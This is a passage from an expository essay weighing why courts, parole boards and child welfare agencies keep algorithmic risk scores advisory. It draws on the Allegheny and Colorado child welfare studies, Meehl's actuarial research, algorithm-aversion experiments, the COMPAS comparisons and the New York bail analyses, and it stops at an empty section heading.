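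Rittenhouse and colleagues compared the county's decisions before and after it began using the tool, drawing on almost 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 11 points more likely to lead to an investigation than those involving white children. The gap then narrowed by 3.3 points, mostly among the high-scoring reports that the county now investigates by default. The gap in removals within three months fell by about half. Some other change could have contributed to these results, though the researchers found no sign that trends for the two groups already differed before the tool. Their 3.3-point estimate is larger than the change from 7.8 to 7.1 points in the table, which counts children instead of reports and covers fewer years.

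Screeners seem to have reduced a disparity that the tool alone would have produced, and the tool may have reduced a disparity in the screeners' own decisions. Screeners were also less likely to follow scores that were wrong because of a technical fault.

### A randomized trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills ran the strongest test so far of what happens when child welfare workers get a risk score. Their trial took place in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Teams of about five workers meet there each weekday morning to review new reports. A computer randomly assigned each household to one of two groups, and the teams could see a score, from 1 to 20, for only one of the groups. Households kept their assignment if someone reported them again.

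As in Allegheny, the score predicted removal from the home within two years. The chance of removal was under 0.5% for a child who scored 1, 14% for one who scored 15 and 48% for one who scored 20. The tool, which had an AUC of 0.76, relied mainly on the family's past contact with the agency and did not use the new allegation.

The researchers then counted hospital visits across the state. Injury visits were 21% lower with the tool, averaging about 0.13 per child compared with 0.17 without it. If the tool had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the result just misses the usual 5% standard. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower with the tool, a difference that just meets the 5% standard. The researchers found no clear change in removals or repeat reports.

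These results are promising but not secure. The team had registered the six outcomes but not the index that combines them. It spelled out the hospital outcomes only in September 2022, six months after the trial ended, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans. The team explained that it had just received the codebooks for the hospital records.

Workers recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see one, but the share of reports they screened in hardly varied with the score, whether or not they could see it. The total number of investigations did not rise either, but the choice of families to investigate improved. When teams had the score, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% otherwise, and the children whom the teams screened out had fewer worrying hospital visits afterwards.

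Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what was new. Siblings, custody and recent changes came up somewhat more often in the notes of meetings where teams had a score. The agency had also often recently visited the families with high scores, so another visit might have achieved little. But the researchers can't rule out that the score, whatever the number was, mainly reminded workers to think about the family's history.

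Colorado law did not allow a third group in which the score alone decided whom to investigate. It requires an investigation when a caller clearly alleges sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and a low score. But a child with a long history may score high even when the new call describes nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect. Grimon and Mills therefore simulated a rule that investigates the 30% of children with the highest scores, the same share that the teams investigated. Even under assumptions that favoured the rule, it did not clearly outperform the teams that had the tool.

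The formula appeared to do worse than the Colorado workers, but it lacked information that they had, the reason for the call. Clinicians in Meehl's studies also often had information that the formula lacked, and it rarely helped them. But the reason for a call is much harder to do without than an impression from an interview. The trial therefore can't show how the workers would compare with a formula that included the allegation.

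Newer evidence suggests that other workers treat scores similarly. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range and noticed very high or low ones, but they seldom changed a decision to match. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm put too much weight on the past and lacked context. The researchers found no principled resistance to algorithms.

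### Why Illinois and Oregon dropped their tools

Illinois dropped its tool because it did not seem to work. In 2016 the state's child welfare department bought Rapid Safety Feedback, a system marketed by the Florida nonprofit Eckerd, without competitive bidding. The system gave each child a score from 1 to 100, meant to be the child's percentage chance of death or serious injury. Project Milk Carton, which draws on reporting by the *Chicago Tribune*, writes that more than 4,100 children scored 90 or above and that 369 children under nine scored 100. If the scores had been right, about 3,700 of those 4,100 children would have died or been seriously injured. So many children scored high that staff could not use the scores to set priorities, and the system failed to flag children whose deaths then made the news. The department's director ended the programme in December 2017, saying that it wasn't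 reliably finding the cases that mattered most.

The thousands of near-certain forecasts are stronger evidence against the tool than a few missed deaths, because outcomes this rare are very hard to predict. According to Project Milk Carton, a peer-reviewed evaluation in 2022 also found no evidence that Rapid Safety Feedback reduced severe maltreatment.

Los Angeles County had a similar experience with an earlier pilot. It correctly identified 171 cases at the highest level of risk but raised 3,829 false alarms, so about 4% of its warnings were right. The county abandoned that project, but by late 2024 it had decided to adopt a different model permanently after a trial in three offices.

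Oregon dropped its Safety at Screening Tool, which followed the Allegheny model, for different reasons. It did so in 2022, weeks after an Associated Press investigation into racial disparities. Grimon and Mills cite Oregon as an example of how worries about bias have held these tools back. Neither they nor Project Milk Carton reports that Oregon found its tool less accurate than its workers. The 2026 findings from Allegheny, which suggest that a score can narrow the racial gap in workers' decisions, came too late to affect Oregon's choice.

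### New federal money

The federal government is now encouraging states to try predictive analytics again. In late May 2026 the Administration for Children and Families, part of the US health department, announced $6 million for pilots in child welfare. According to Project Milk Carton, the funding notice offers up to ten awards of $400,000 to $600,000 to state, territorial and tribal agencies. Eligible uses include informing decisions at hotline intake and flagging high-risk cases during investigations. Further rounds are due in 2027 and 2028.

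Some of the new tools are mainly for tasks other than deciding whom to investigate. Indiana has begun a three-year, $600,000 federal pilot of an algorithm that matches foster children with families, according to Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026). New York City has used predictive scores since 2018, but its agency says they only help staff choose which cases to review, according to Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing*, a critical account of the system.

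## The view that resistance is a mistake

Paul Meehl and his allies thought that people who preferred their own judgment to a formula overestimated how good that judgment was. If so, a parole board that treats a risk score as mere advice makes avoidable errors that harm prisoners and future victims. Grove and Meehl wrote that using the less accurate method for decisions like these "is not only unscientific and irrational, it is unethical."

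### The case against professional judgment

Between October 1977 and May 1978, interviewers for Pennsylvania's parole board saw 1,035 prisoners and rated their prospects, including the risk of future crime. The board reached a final decision in 743 cases. It granted parole in 85% of them and departed from the interviewer's recommendation only once. About a quarter of the parolees failed within a year. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, report that none of the interviewers' ratings predicted any of the outcomes. The highest correlation was 0.06. A formula using three facts the interviewers also had (the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules) reached 0.22, which is still weak because it explains only about 5% of the variation.

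Researchers could observe outcomes only for the prisoners whom the board released, a problem known as selective labels. If the interviewers had correctly kept the most dangerous prisoners in prison, their ratings would look less accurate than they were. This problem is real, and Dawes and colleagues are too quick to dismiss such explanations as imagined and unsupported by data. But the board held back only 15% of the prisoners, which would weaken a strong correlation somewhat but would not normally eliminate it.

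Dawes and colleagues suggest that the interviewers go on trusting ratings that are such poor predictors because people confuse explaining an outcome with predicting it. After a parolee commits a robbery, an interviewer can find warning signs in the file, but does not think of the other parolees who had the same signs and stayed out of trouble. Few professionals keep records that would correct this impression, and even good feedback may not be enough. Grove and Meehl cite an experiment in which Goldberg told people immediately whether each of their 861 diagnoses was right, and they still did much worse than a formula that added up four test scores.

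Knowing a subject well can make people more likely to ignore a good rule. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people which of several baseball players had won an annual award, and told them, correctly, that the player whose team finished highest won 70% of the time. According to Dawes and colleagues, people who knew a lot about baseball used the rule less and got fewer answers right than those who knew little. Both groups would have done better by following the rule every time.

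Grove and Meehl suggested that professionals also resist formulas because they fear losing work. They imagined telling 20 social workers who write reports for judges that two of them, with a formula and a supervisor, could do the work of all 20. Even people whose jobs are safe may resent being told that a clerk with a table could match them. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But Grove and Meehl thought the biggest cause of resistance was probably poor scientific training. Many clinicians did not know that anyone had compared their judgment with formulas. Grove and Meehl did not test any of these explanations.

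A newer version of the case concerns how much judgments vary. In their 2021 book *Noise*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use "noise" to mean unwanted variation in judgments of the same case. They divide the average squared error of a set of judgments into two parts:

*mean squared error = bias² + noise²*

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose that prisoners of a certain kind have a 30% chance of rearrest. Parole examiners put it at 35% on average, but their estimates have a standard deviation of 10 points. Their mean squared error is 125, of which 25 comes from bias and 100 from noise. A formula that always puts the chance at 40% has twice the bias but no noise, so its mean squared error is 100. A crude formula can therefore beat examiners who are closer to the truth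 on average. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, also list lower noise as one reason algorithms often do better than people.

The equation treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, but a parole board may not. It also ignores how errors are distributed among prisoners. The formula in the example overestimates the risk for every prisoner of that kind, while some of the examiners would have got it right. Two officials who agree about a risk may also decide differently because one will tolerate more of it. A legislature might want to eliminate that variation, but how much risk to tolerate is a policy question that a better forecast could not settle.

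### Five objections and the replies

Grove and Meehl answered 17 objections that they often heard from clinicians. The one with the widest appeal is that statistics describe groups, while an official has to decide about one person. They reply that a patient considering a risky operation would want to know how often it works and how often it kills, and would not be satisfied with a doctor who said that every patient is unique. They also imagine a dictator who makes a captive play Russian roulette but lets him choose between a revolver with one bullet and one with five. The captive will play only once, but he would be foolish to ignore the odds.

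This succeeds as an argument about prediction, because a parole board member who thinks a particular prisoner will reoffend is also relying on experience of other people. But the patient and the captive are choosing a risk for themselves. A prisoner whom a board keeps inside because of what similar people did has a complaint about fairness even if the odds are accurate. Another difficulty, which Grove and Meehl acknowledge, is that everyone belongs to many groups with different rates. Meehl's estimated chance of dying within a year depended on whether an actuary considered only his age, 75, or also his damaged heart valve and his daily five-mile walk.

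Agencies that use advisory scores often raise another objection, that there is no conflict because they use both the score and human judgment. Grove and Meehl reply that the two often disagree about a case, and then someone has to choose between them. If a formula predicts that an applicant to dental school will do well and the admissions committee predicts that he will do badly, the school cannot both admit and reject him. This reply defeats a vague promise to "consider everything", but it is less effective against a definite rule, such as following the score unless one of a few listed facts is present. Such a rule gives a single answer in each case, and researchers can test whether it does better than the score alone.

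Some clinicians accept the research but say it does not apply to them. Grove and Meehl's most successful reply is that if only one or two clinicians in 100 beat the formula, no clinician should assume they are one of the exceptions without a record to prove it. A parole board member could answer this by writing down forecasts and checking them later, but until then has no evidence of being an exception.

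Clinicians also object that a formula treats people like objects. Grove and Meehl reply that a doctor who picks a drug because trials support it can still be kind to the patient, and that a clinician who uses a worse method because it feels warmer is putting their own feelings ahead of the patient's good. Dawes and colleagues describe how the psychology department at the University of Oregon applied similar reasoning to admissions. Dawes had found that a formula could have screened out 55% of the applicants whom the admissions committee rejected, without screening out anyone it accepted. When the department adopted the formula, he secretly passed along some applicants who had failed the screen but seemed to have special strengths. The committee did not notice, and rated none of them highly enough for a real chance of admission. The department later told prospective applicants the formula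 and their chances at different scores, so that those with no hope could save the $25 fee, but some people still called it dehumanizing.

The reply works well in medicine, where doctor and patient usually want the same thing, but it is weaker in parole. A board that keeps someone in prison is mainly protecting other people, so it cannot defend the formula by saying that accuracy is good for the prisoner. An accurate forecast may help the prisoner, but it may also lead to more years in prison.

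Finally, some clinicians say that their job is to change behaviour, not just predict it. Grove and Meehl answer that anyone who chooses a treatment is predicting that it will help. That is true, but most risk scores do not predict whether a treatment will help. The score in Colorado's child welfare trial, for example, did not estimate how much an investigation would help the child. A formula could in principle predict that benefit, but an agency with only a risk score does not have one.

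### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Meehl's generation inferred the reasons for resistance mostly from arguments with colleagues. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested one possible cause in five experiments. In the first, 361 people, mostly in their early twenties, played business school admissions officers and were asked to forecast how well real past students had done, using eight facts such as test scores and interview quality. Before the paid part, one group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were, a second saw how accurate a statistical model had been for 15 students, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students.

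The model's forecasts were more accurate than the participants' in all five experiments. In the business school task, its forecasts correlated with the outcomes at 0.53, compared with 0.16 for the participants'. In another task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers, the participants' average error was almost twice the model's. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Of those who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model do better, yet this group was still among the least likely to choose it. When Dietvorst and colleagues looked only at people who had seen the model do better, the effect was statistically clear in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison.

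Participants judged the model's mistakes more harshly than their own. Seeing the model's results reduced their confidence in it in all four of those experiments, while seeing the human forecasts, which had larger errors, reduced confidence in those forecasts in only one. Even people who were equally confident in both usually chose the human forecasts. Participants who had not seen the model perform had more confidence in it than in the human forecasts, so they did not start out prejudiced against it.

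That last result helps explain an apparently opposite finding. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found in six experiments that ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included forecasting the popularity of songs and guessing who would be attracted to whom. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people with forecasting experience. NSI's *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization* (2019), a summary of a talk by Logg, reports that a sample of national security professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on algorithmic advice less than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result.

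People do not generally dislike algorithms. They seem to turn against one mainly when they see it make mistakes or when the alternative is their own judgment, and officials with risk scores are often in both situations. It is harder to say how strong the effect would be in a courtroom, because the participants in Dietvorst's experiments were students and online workers who stood to lose a few dollars and whose forecasts could not send anyone to jail.

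In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) ran three further experiments and concluded that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. An advisory score gives officials much more control than that.

Sunstein and Gaffe find several causes of aversion to algorithms in the research, and only some of them are mistakes. A person who doesn't know why algorithms perform well, or who forgives a human error but not an identical algorithmic one, is reasoning badly. A person who believes that an expert has special knowledge may be right or wrong, depending on the expert. But wanting to make one's own choices, or feeling moral unease about a machine deciding someone's bail, is not a false belief about accuracy, so better evidence might not change it. Sunstein and Gaffe also say that preferring a person is not a mistake when the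 person predicts better, and may or may not be one when nobody knows which predicts better.

### From a judge's override to a legislature's choice

Aversion to algorithms plausibly explains many overrides. A judge who releases a low-scoring defendant and later reads about his next crime has seen the score fail. The judge may also have made their own forecast, the alternative to a score that people seem most reluctant to give up. However, the caseworkers Eiermann and colleagues studied did not object to algorithms on principle.

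Legislators, unlike judges, do not forecast what individual defendants will do, so a formula does not compete with their own judgment. In the last of Dietvorst's 2015 experiments, participants chose between the model's forecasts and another person's. They were more willing to bet on the model than participants in earlier experiments who had to give up their own forecasts to do so. The researchers warn against reading too much into a comparison between separate experiments. But if the pattern holds, legislators should be more willing than judges to let a score decide, yet most have kept scores advisory.

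Aversion could still influence them indirectly. Judges and social workers could persuade lawmakers to protect their discretion, or voters could punish politicians for handing decisions to a formula. Sunstein and Gaffe expect that agencies may meet serious public resistance. Confirming either account would require evidence that professional bodies shaped the laws, or that lawmakers or voters doubted the scores' accuracy. The fights over California's bail law and Oregon's child welfare tool offer little such evidence, since business interests and worries about race drove much of the opposition.

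Professional self-interest also explains the history poorly. In the 1970s the federal parole board adopted guidelines that limited its own discretion. In 1984 Congress restricted the discretion of federal judges, despite their high professional standing. Burgess knew how well his own table predicted and still wanted parole boards to keep broad discretion, so neither ignorance of the research nor fear for his job can explain his view.

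The experiments also suggest that people abandon algorithms after seeing them fail. But Illinois made its parole scores advisory from the start, in 1933, before the parole board had seen the scores get anything wrong. In 2017 the state's child welfare department dropped a tool after visible failures, but the tool was bad, so the decision is not evidence of irrational aversion.

When parole boards in Alabama and West Virginia depart from risk scores, they mostly keep people in prison, and Allegheny County's rules make a low score easier to override than a high one. A general distrust of formulas should lead officials to depart from scores in both directions, releasing some high-risk people as well as holding some low-risk ones. These officials seem to care more about which kind of mistake is made than about whether a person or a formula makes it.

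## The view that the gain in accuracy is too small to matter

Officials may keep the decision because the formulas researchers have offered them predict only slightly better than they do. According to this view, they would defer to a formula that predicted much better. A board that let a score decide would have to defend releases it could no longer prevent, and a few more correct forecasts may not seem worth the trouble. Unlike Meehl's explanation, this one does not assume that officials overrate their own judgment. It can be tested, because it implies that the tools that most outperform officials should have the most authority.

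### How accurate the tools are

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi collect the main estimates of accuracy. A review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. For nine tools used in sentencing, AUCs ranged from 0.42 (worse than guessing) to 0.82, but only from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. An older analysis of 68 studies from thirteen countries found average AUCs of 0.66 for any offending, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending.

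More advanced methods have not clearly improved on this. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* (2025) lists machine learning studies of general reoffending with AUCs from 0.69 to 0.82. Those studies covered different groups of people, so the higher figures may not be due to the method. Direct comparisons of machine learning with older techniques have had mixed results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that machine learning helps most with rich data such as images and text, while a criminal justice file usually contains a few facts about age, record, pending charges and work.

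Suppose an agency has released 1,000 people, 300 of whom will be rearrested, and a tool flags the 300 people with the highest scores. The number of wrong flags depends on the AUC but also on how the scores are distributed. The table assumes that scores follow bell curves of the same width among people who are rearrested and people who are not.

| AUC | Flagged and rearrested | Flagged but not rearrested |
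| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 (guessing) | 90 | 210 |
| 0.57 | 109 | 191 |
| 0.64 | 128 | 172 |
| 0.73 | 156 | 144 |
| 0.75 | 162 | 138 |
| 0.90 | 219 | 81 |

Because the tool flags as many people as will be rearrested, the last column is also the number of rearrested people it misses. A tool with an AUC of 0.73, the top of the pretrial range, makes 288 mistakes in all, only 12 fewer than the 300 an official would make by predicting that nobody will be rearrested. A tool at the bottom of the range makes 344. An agency that detained everyone the tool flagged would therefore hold roughly 140 to 170 people who would not have been rearrested. The flags are still informative, because at an AUC of 0.73 about 52% of the people flagged are rearrested, compared with 21% of the others.

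Officials also need to know whether the percentages attached to scores are right. A tool is calibrated if, among people it gives a 10% chance of rearrest, about 10% are rearrested. A tool can rank people well and still exaggerate everyone's risk, as the Illinois parole table did by the late 1930s. Few validation studies report calibration.

These figures compare tools with guessing or with perfection, but whether the gain is too small to matter depends on how the tools compare with officials. A tool with an AUC of 0.70 would greatly help a judge whose own forecasts scored 0.55 but would not help one whose forecasts scored 0.70. Judges do not usually write down forecasts, so researchers have had to find other ways to make the comparison.

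### Laypeople against COMPAS

The best-known evidence that the tools have little advantage is a comparison with people who have no legal training. For *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) recruited 400 people online and showed each 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida. The descriptions gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and numbers of adult and juvenile offences. Participants guessed whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

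Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula using only age and number of prior convictions did about as well as COMPAS, which they described as having 137 features. According to Dartmouth's account of the research, *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), COMPAS had by then assessed more than a million offenders. COMPAS's owner, equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items measured people's needs and did not feed into the risk score. That correction to the number is fair, but it doesn't explain why a formula with two facts did about as well.

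But the experiment was unusually favourable to the participants. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, pointed out that Dressel and Farid told participants after every guess whether they were right. Judges rarely get such feedback. The descriptions also contained only a few facts, all of them relevant, whereas a judge also considers reports, statements from lawyers and victims, and the defendant's demeanour. Close to half of the defendants had been rearrested, so participants who assumed that reoffending was common were roughly right.

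Lin and colleagues varied these conditions in experiments with 645 people, who made 32,250 predictions and could earn a bonus for accuracy. When they repeated the original set-up, they got nearly the same result, with participants right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. Without feedback, participants scored 62%. The gap was much larger for predictions of rearrest for a violent crime, which happened to only 11% of the defendants. COMPAS scored 89%, while participants without feedback scored 60% because they predicted rearrest far too often, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare it was. Participants who received feedback scored 83%.

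Predicting that no defendant would be rearrested for violence would also have been right 89% of the time, so COMPAS's lead on that task does not show that it could identify the defendants who would be. Lin and colleagues therefore also compared how well people and tools ranked cases. One of their data sets covered people on probation, of whom about 90 in every 1,000 went back to prison. Participants read descriptions that included ten further factors, such as work and drug use, and received no feedback. The half they considered riskiest would contain about 52 of those 90, hardly more than the 45 expected by chance. Ranking by the LSI-R would put about 67 in the riskiest half, and ranking by a formula that the researchers fitted to the data would put about 72 there.

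When participants saw only a few simple facts, they ranked people about as well as the formulas did. Extra information did not make their rankings worse, but they mostly did not use it, while the formulas did. So the size of the gain depends on the task. A tool that uses little more than age and criminal record, such as the PSA, may offer only a small advantage to someone who focuses on the same facts.

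Unlike these participants, judges have experience and could know things that no description includes, but they may not use all that information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an experiment by Dhami and Ayton in which a rule with only two factors best described the bail decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. In a 1975 study, judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

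*Psychological AI*, a 2023 article, still repeats the claim that COMPAS is no better than an untrained person, and does not mention the qualifications about feedback and base rates.

### Limits on what anyone can predict

If the future is mostly unpredictable, neither an official nor a formula can be very accurate, and there is less room for one to beat the other. The Fragile Families Challenge tested how much of people's lives researchers could predict with good data from a long-running survey of American children and their families. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, a 2025 paper on measuring accuracy, describes how 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes from the survey's sixth wave, including whether a family had been evicted and whether a parent had been laid off. Some teams built models from theory, and others fed in as many variables as they could.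 The organizers scored every entry on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

Matthew Salganik and the other organizers reported in 2020 that even the best entries were not very accurate and did only slightly better than a simple benchmark model. The best models explained about a fifth of the variation in the two most predictable outcomes, school grades and material hardship, and much less in the other four. The six scores are hard to compare because the outcomes differed in how common they were. About 6% of families in the teams' data had been evicted, while 21% had experienced a layoff.

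Some of the same researchers then interviewed 40 families from the survey to find out why prediction had been so hard. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, concluded that the sources of unpredictability they found might apply widely. But the limits may not be the same for every outcome or every kind of data. In *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025), models using essays by people born in Britain in 1958 predicted their cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, expert assessments or genetic data. These results may not extend to people growing up today, according to the study.

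The Challenge supports this view less than it first appears to, because it compared models with each other and with a benchmark, but not with caseworkers. Even if the best possible formula is not very accurate, officials could still be much less accurate.

Crime also seems less predictable than it is partly because of how researchers measure reoffending. They usually count people as having reoffended if police arrest them again or a court convicts them. Many offenders are never caught, and police sometimes arrest innocent people. If a tool flags 100 people, 60 of them commit a new crime and police arrest 40 of those 60, the tool will seem to have been wrong about 60 people when it was wrong about 40.

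The same problem can make a tool look better than it is. If police patrol one neighbourhood heavily, its residents will have longer arrest records and a higher chance of another arrest. A tool that counts past arrests will predict new ones quite well, partly because it predicts where police patrol. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies of missed court dates, which the courts themselves record and which depend less on police resources.

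### What New York's bail records reveal

Comparing a formula with working judges is difficult because nobody sees how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, a problem known as selective labels. Suppose two defendants have the same age, charge and criminal record. The judge releases one, who brings his employer to the hearing, and jails the other, who seems likely to flee. If the first man returns for trial, a researcher who sees only the records might assume the second would have returned too and conclude that the judge was wrong to jail him. But the judge may have noticed something important missing from the records. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes the general problem of evaluating a new way of making decisions with data from the old one.

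Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, avoided much of this problem by using New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013. They used only information available to the judges to train an algorithm that builds many decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The city's courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are much more lenient than others, so researchers can compare how different judges treat similar groups of defendants.

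For example, suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants, and one releases 90 while the other releases 80. The records show how all 90 defendants released by the lenient judge behaved. The researchers can use the algorithm to remove the 10 riskiest, leaving 80. If fewer of those 80 miss court than of the 80 the stricter judge released, the algorithm has chosen better, and the comparison doesn't require guessing how a jailed defendant would have behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions.

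In the simulations, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, so the algorithm would not necessarily have prevented a quarter of robberies or assaults. It could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

The judges systematically gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people who faced minor charges and treating low-risk people who faced serious charges as though they were high-risk. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk, rather than only the riskiest. A model of the judges' own decisions also did better than the judges, as Goldberg's models of clinicians had done better than the clinicians.

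A small improvement in ranking can make a substantial difference to outcomes, so even tools with modest AUCs can produce gains this large. In the table above, raising the AUC from 0.64 to 0.73 reduces the number of rearrested people the tool misses from 172 to 144, or 16%. American judges decide whether to jail or release a defendant millions of times a year, so even a small gain per case could affect many people.

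Defenders of the view can reply that no judge had been offered Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm. The PSA is much simpler, and in a randomized trial in Wisconsin its recommendations alone would have been wrong more often than the judges were. Judges may also have aims that the algorithm ignored, such as keeping a defendant in work. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the gains remained when they allowed for concern about defendants' jobs or marriages, but they could not check every such concern.

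Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, used the same bail records but assumed less about what judges want and know. He tested whether each judge's decisions were consistent. A judge who is willing to release people with a 50% chance of missing court should not jail similar people whose chance is only 30%. A lenient judge will accept more risk than a strict one, but each should apply the same limit to similar defendants. Rambachan looked for judges who released one group of defendants and jailed another that must have been less risky. He couldn't observe how often the jailed defendants would have missed court, so he worked out the highest plausible figure from the outcomes of defendants released by more lenient judges.

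At least 20% of the 25 judges who heard the most cases, or at least five judges, failed this test (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*). Those 25 judges heard 243,118 cases between them. The true share of judges who make mistakes could be higher, because the test can miss some mistakes.

The test still relies on the assumption that only certain facts affect how much risk a judge will accept. Rambachan and Ludwig tried several versions of this assumption, including one in which only race and age mattered and another in which only race and whether the defendant faced a felony charge did. A judge who accepts more risk from married defendants, to avoid harming their families, could fail the test without having misjudged anyone's risk. New York also changed its bail rules substantially in 2019, so the findings may not apply to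 its judges now.

The mistakes were concentrated among defendants with very low or very high risk, whom the judges did not distinguish sharply enough. In a 2022 draft of the paper, Rambachan simulated an algorithm taking over only those decisions. On a measure that combined missed court dates with the number of people detained, results improved by up to 20% under cautious assumptions. When the algorithm replaced the judges entirely, results could be up to 25% worse, depending on how the measure weighted missed court dates against detentions. Because a formula can do much better than people in some cases and no better in others, an average gain like the 10% in Grove's meta-analysis is a poor guide to which decisions an agency should hand over.

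### Whether authority has followed accuracy

If officials were waiting for a large enough gain in accuracy, more accurate tools should have more authority. Officials do seem to reject very inaccurate tools. Illinois dropped its child welfare tool after it produced thousands of absurdly high scores, and Los Angeles County abandoned a pilot in which about 4% of the most serious warnings were right.

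Above that minimum, it is hard to find a link between a score's accuracy and its influence. In 2011, Kentucky's legislature gave bail scores more influence without changing the way they were calculated. The federal parole board's Salient Factor Score was the same sort of instrument as Burgess's table, but it had much more influence on release dates. Hawaii and Louisiana also give parole scores more influence than most other states do.

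Allegheny County gives the tool more authority when the score is high than when it is low, although in the corrected data the tool was not clearly more accurate than the workers. The county's rule makes more sense as a way to avoid missing a child in danger than as a response to the tool's accuracy.

Machine learning provides a further, weaker test. Some published models have higher AUCs than the tools in use, but courts and parole boards have hardly adopted them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest this may be partly because it is hard to see how the models work. But agencies may also have noticed that machine learning does not reliably beat simpler methods, which would fit the view that they want a larger gain.

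People probably also don't know how small the gain is. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* (2021) reports a survey that asked people how often algorithms make mistakes when they predict reoffending or loan repayment. Respondents underestimated the error rates of both kinds of algorithm and wanted the rates to be even lower than their estimates. This suggests that many people hold algorithms to a separate standard, rather than asking only whether they make fewer mistakes than officials. The underestimates also make it less likely that public resistance comes from an accurate understanding of the tools' limits. Yet credit scores are well established in Germany despite their errors.

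All the risk tools that courts and parole boards have used fall within a fairly narrow range of accuracy, so officials might still give up their discretion to a tool with an AUC of 0.90. But a small gain is still worth having if it takes little money or effort, and a score based on facts already in the file takes little of either to produce. Officials who turn down such a gain must think they would lose something else by accepting it.

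## The view that a public decision is more than a prediction

On this view, officials keep the decision because even an accurate forecast settles only part of it. If they let a risk score decide, they might lose the freedom to pursue aims other than preventing crime. A criminal sentence should also fit what the offender deserves, deter others, leave room for mercy and follow a hearing at which the defendant can speak. Parole boards weigh some of the same things.

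### Aims that a forecast leaves out

Some aims of a public decision, such as punishing people as they deserve, conflict with prediction in ways that better data would not resolve. A 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend than a 45-year-old who committed the same crime, so an accurate tool will give him a higher risk score. A judge who sentences by risk will therefore give him more time than the older man, though many people think he deserves less because he is less mature and so less to blame.

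The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt made the best-known case against actuarial methods in his book *Against Prediction* (2007). He argued that they can fail even at reducing crime, because the result depends on how people respond. Suppose courts punish a high-risk group more harshly and everyone else more leniently. If this prevents 10 crimes in the high-risk group but leads to 20 more among everyone else, crime rises even though every forecast was right. Harcourt also described a "ratchet". When police concentrate on one group, they catch more of its offenders, so the group makes up more of the prison population and looks even riskier in the next set of data. Finally, he argued that relying on prediction changes people's idea of justice, so that they come to believe an offender deserves whatever punishment fits the risk.

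Whether crime would rise in this way is an empirical question, and it is hard to measure how strongly different groups respond to punishment. The argument about justice doesn't depend on the answer. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue more generally that automated decisions often rely too much on what can be counted, and that this changes the nature of the decision.

However, matching punishment to what an offender deserves does not by itself require discretion. The federal parole grid and the 1987 sentencing guidelines both converted the seriousness of an offence into months in prison. That aim is a good reason not to base a sentence on a risk score alone, but it is a weaker objection to a rule that combines risk with seriousness. Defending discretion against such a rule requires an appeal to something nobody can write down in advance, such as mercy.

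The view also explains discretion in bail less well than in sentencing. A bail decision depends mainly on predictions, and desert is not a proper reason to jail a defendant who has not been convicted. If risk scores stayed advisory because public decisions have aims besides prediction, legislatures should have let a formula decide bail first, but judges are usually free to ignore bail scores too.

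### Giving prisoners a reason to change

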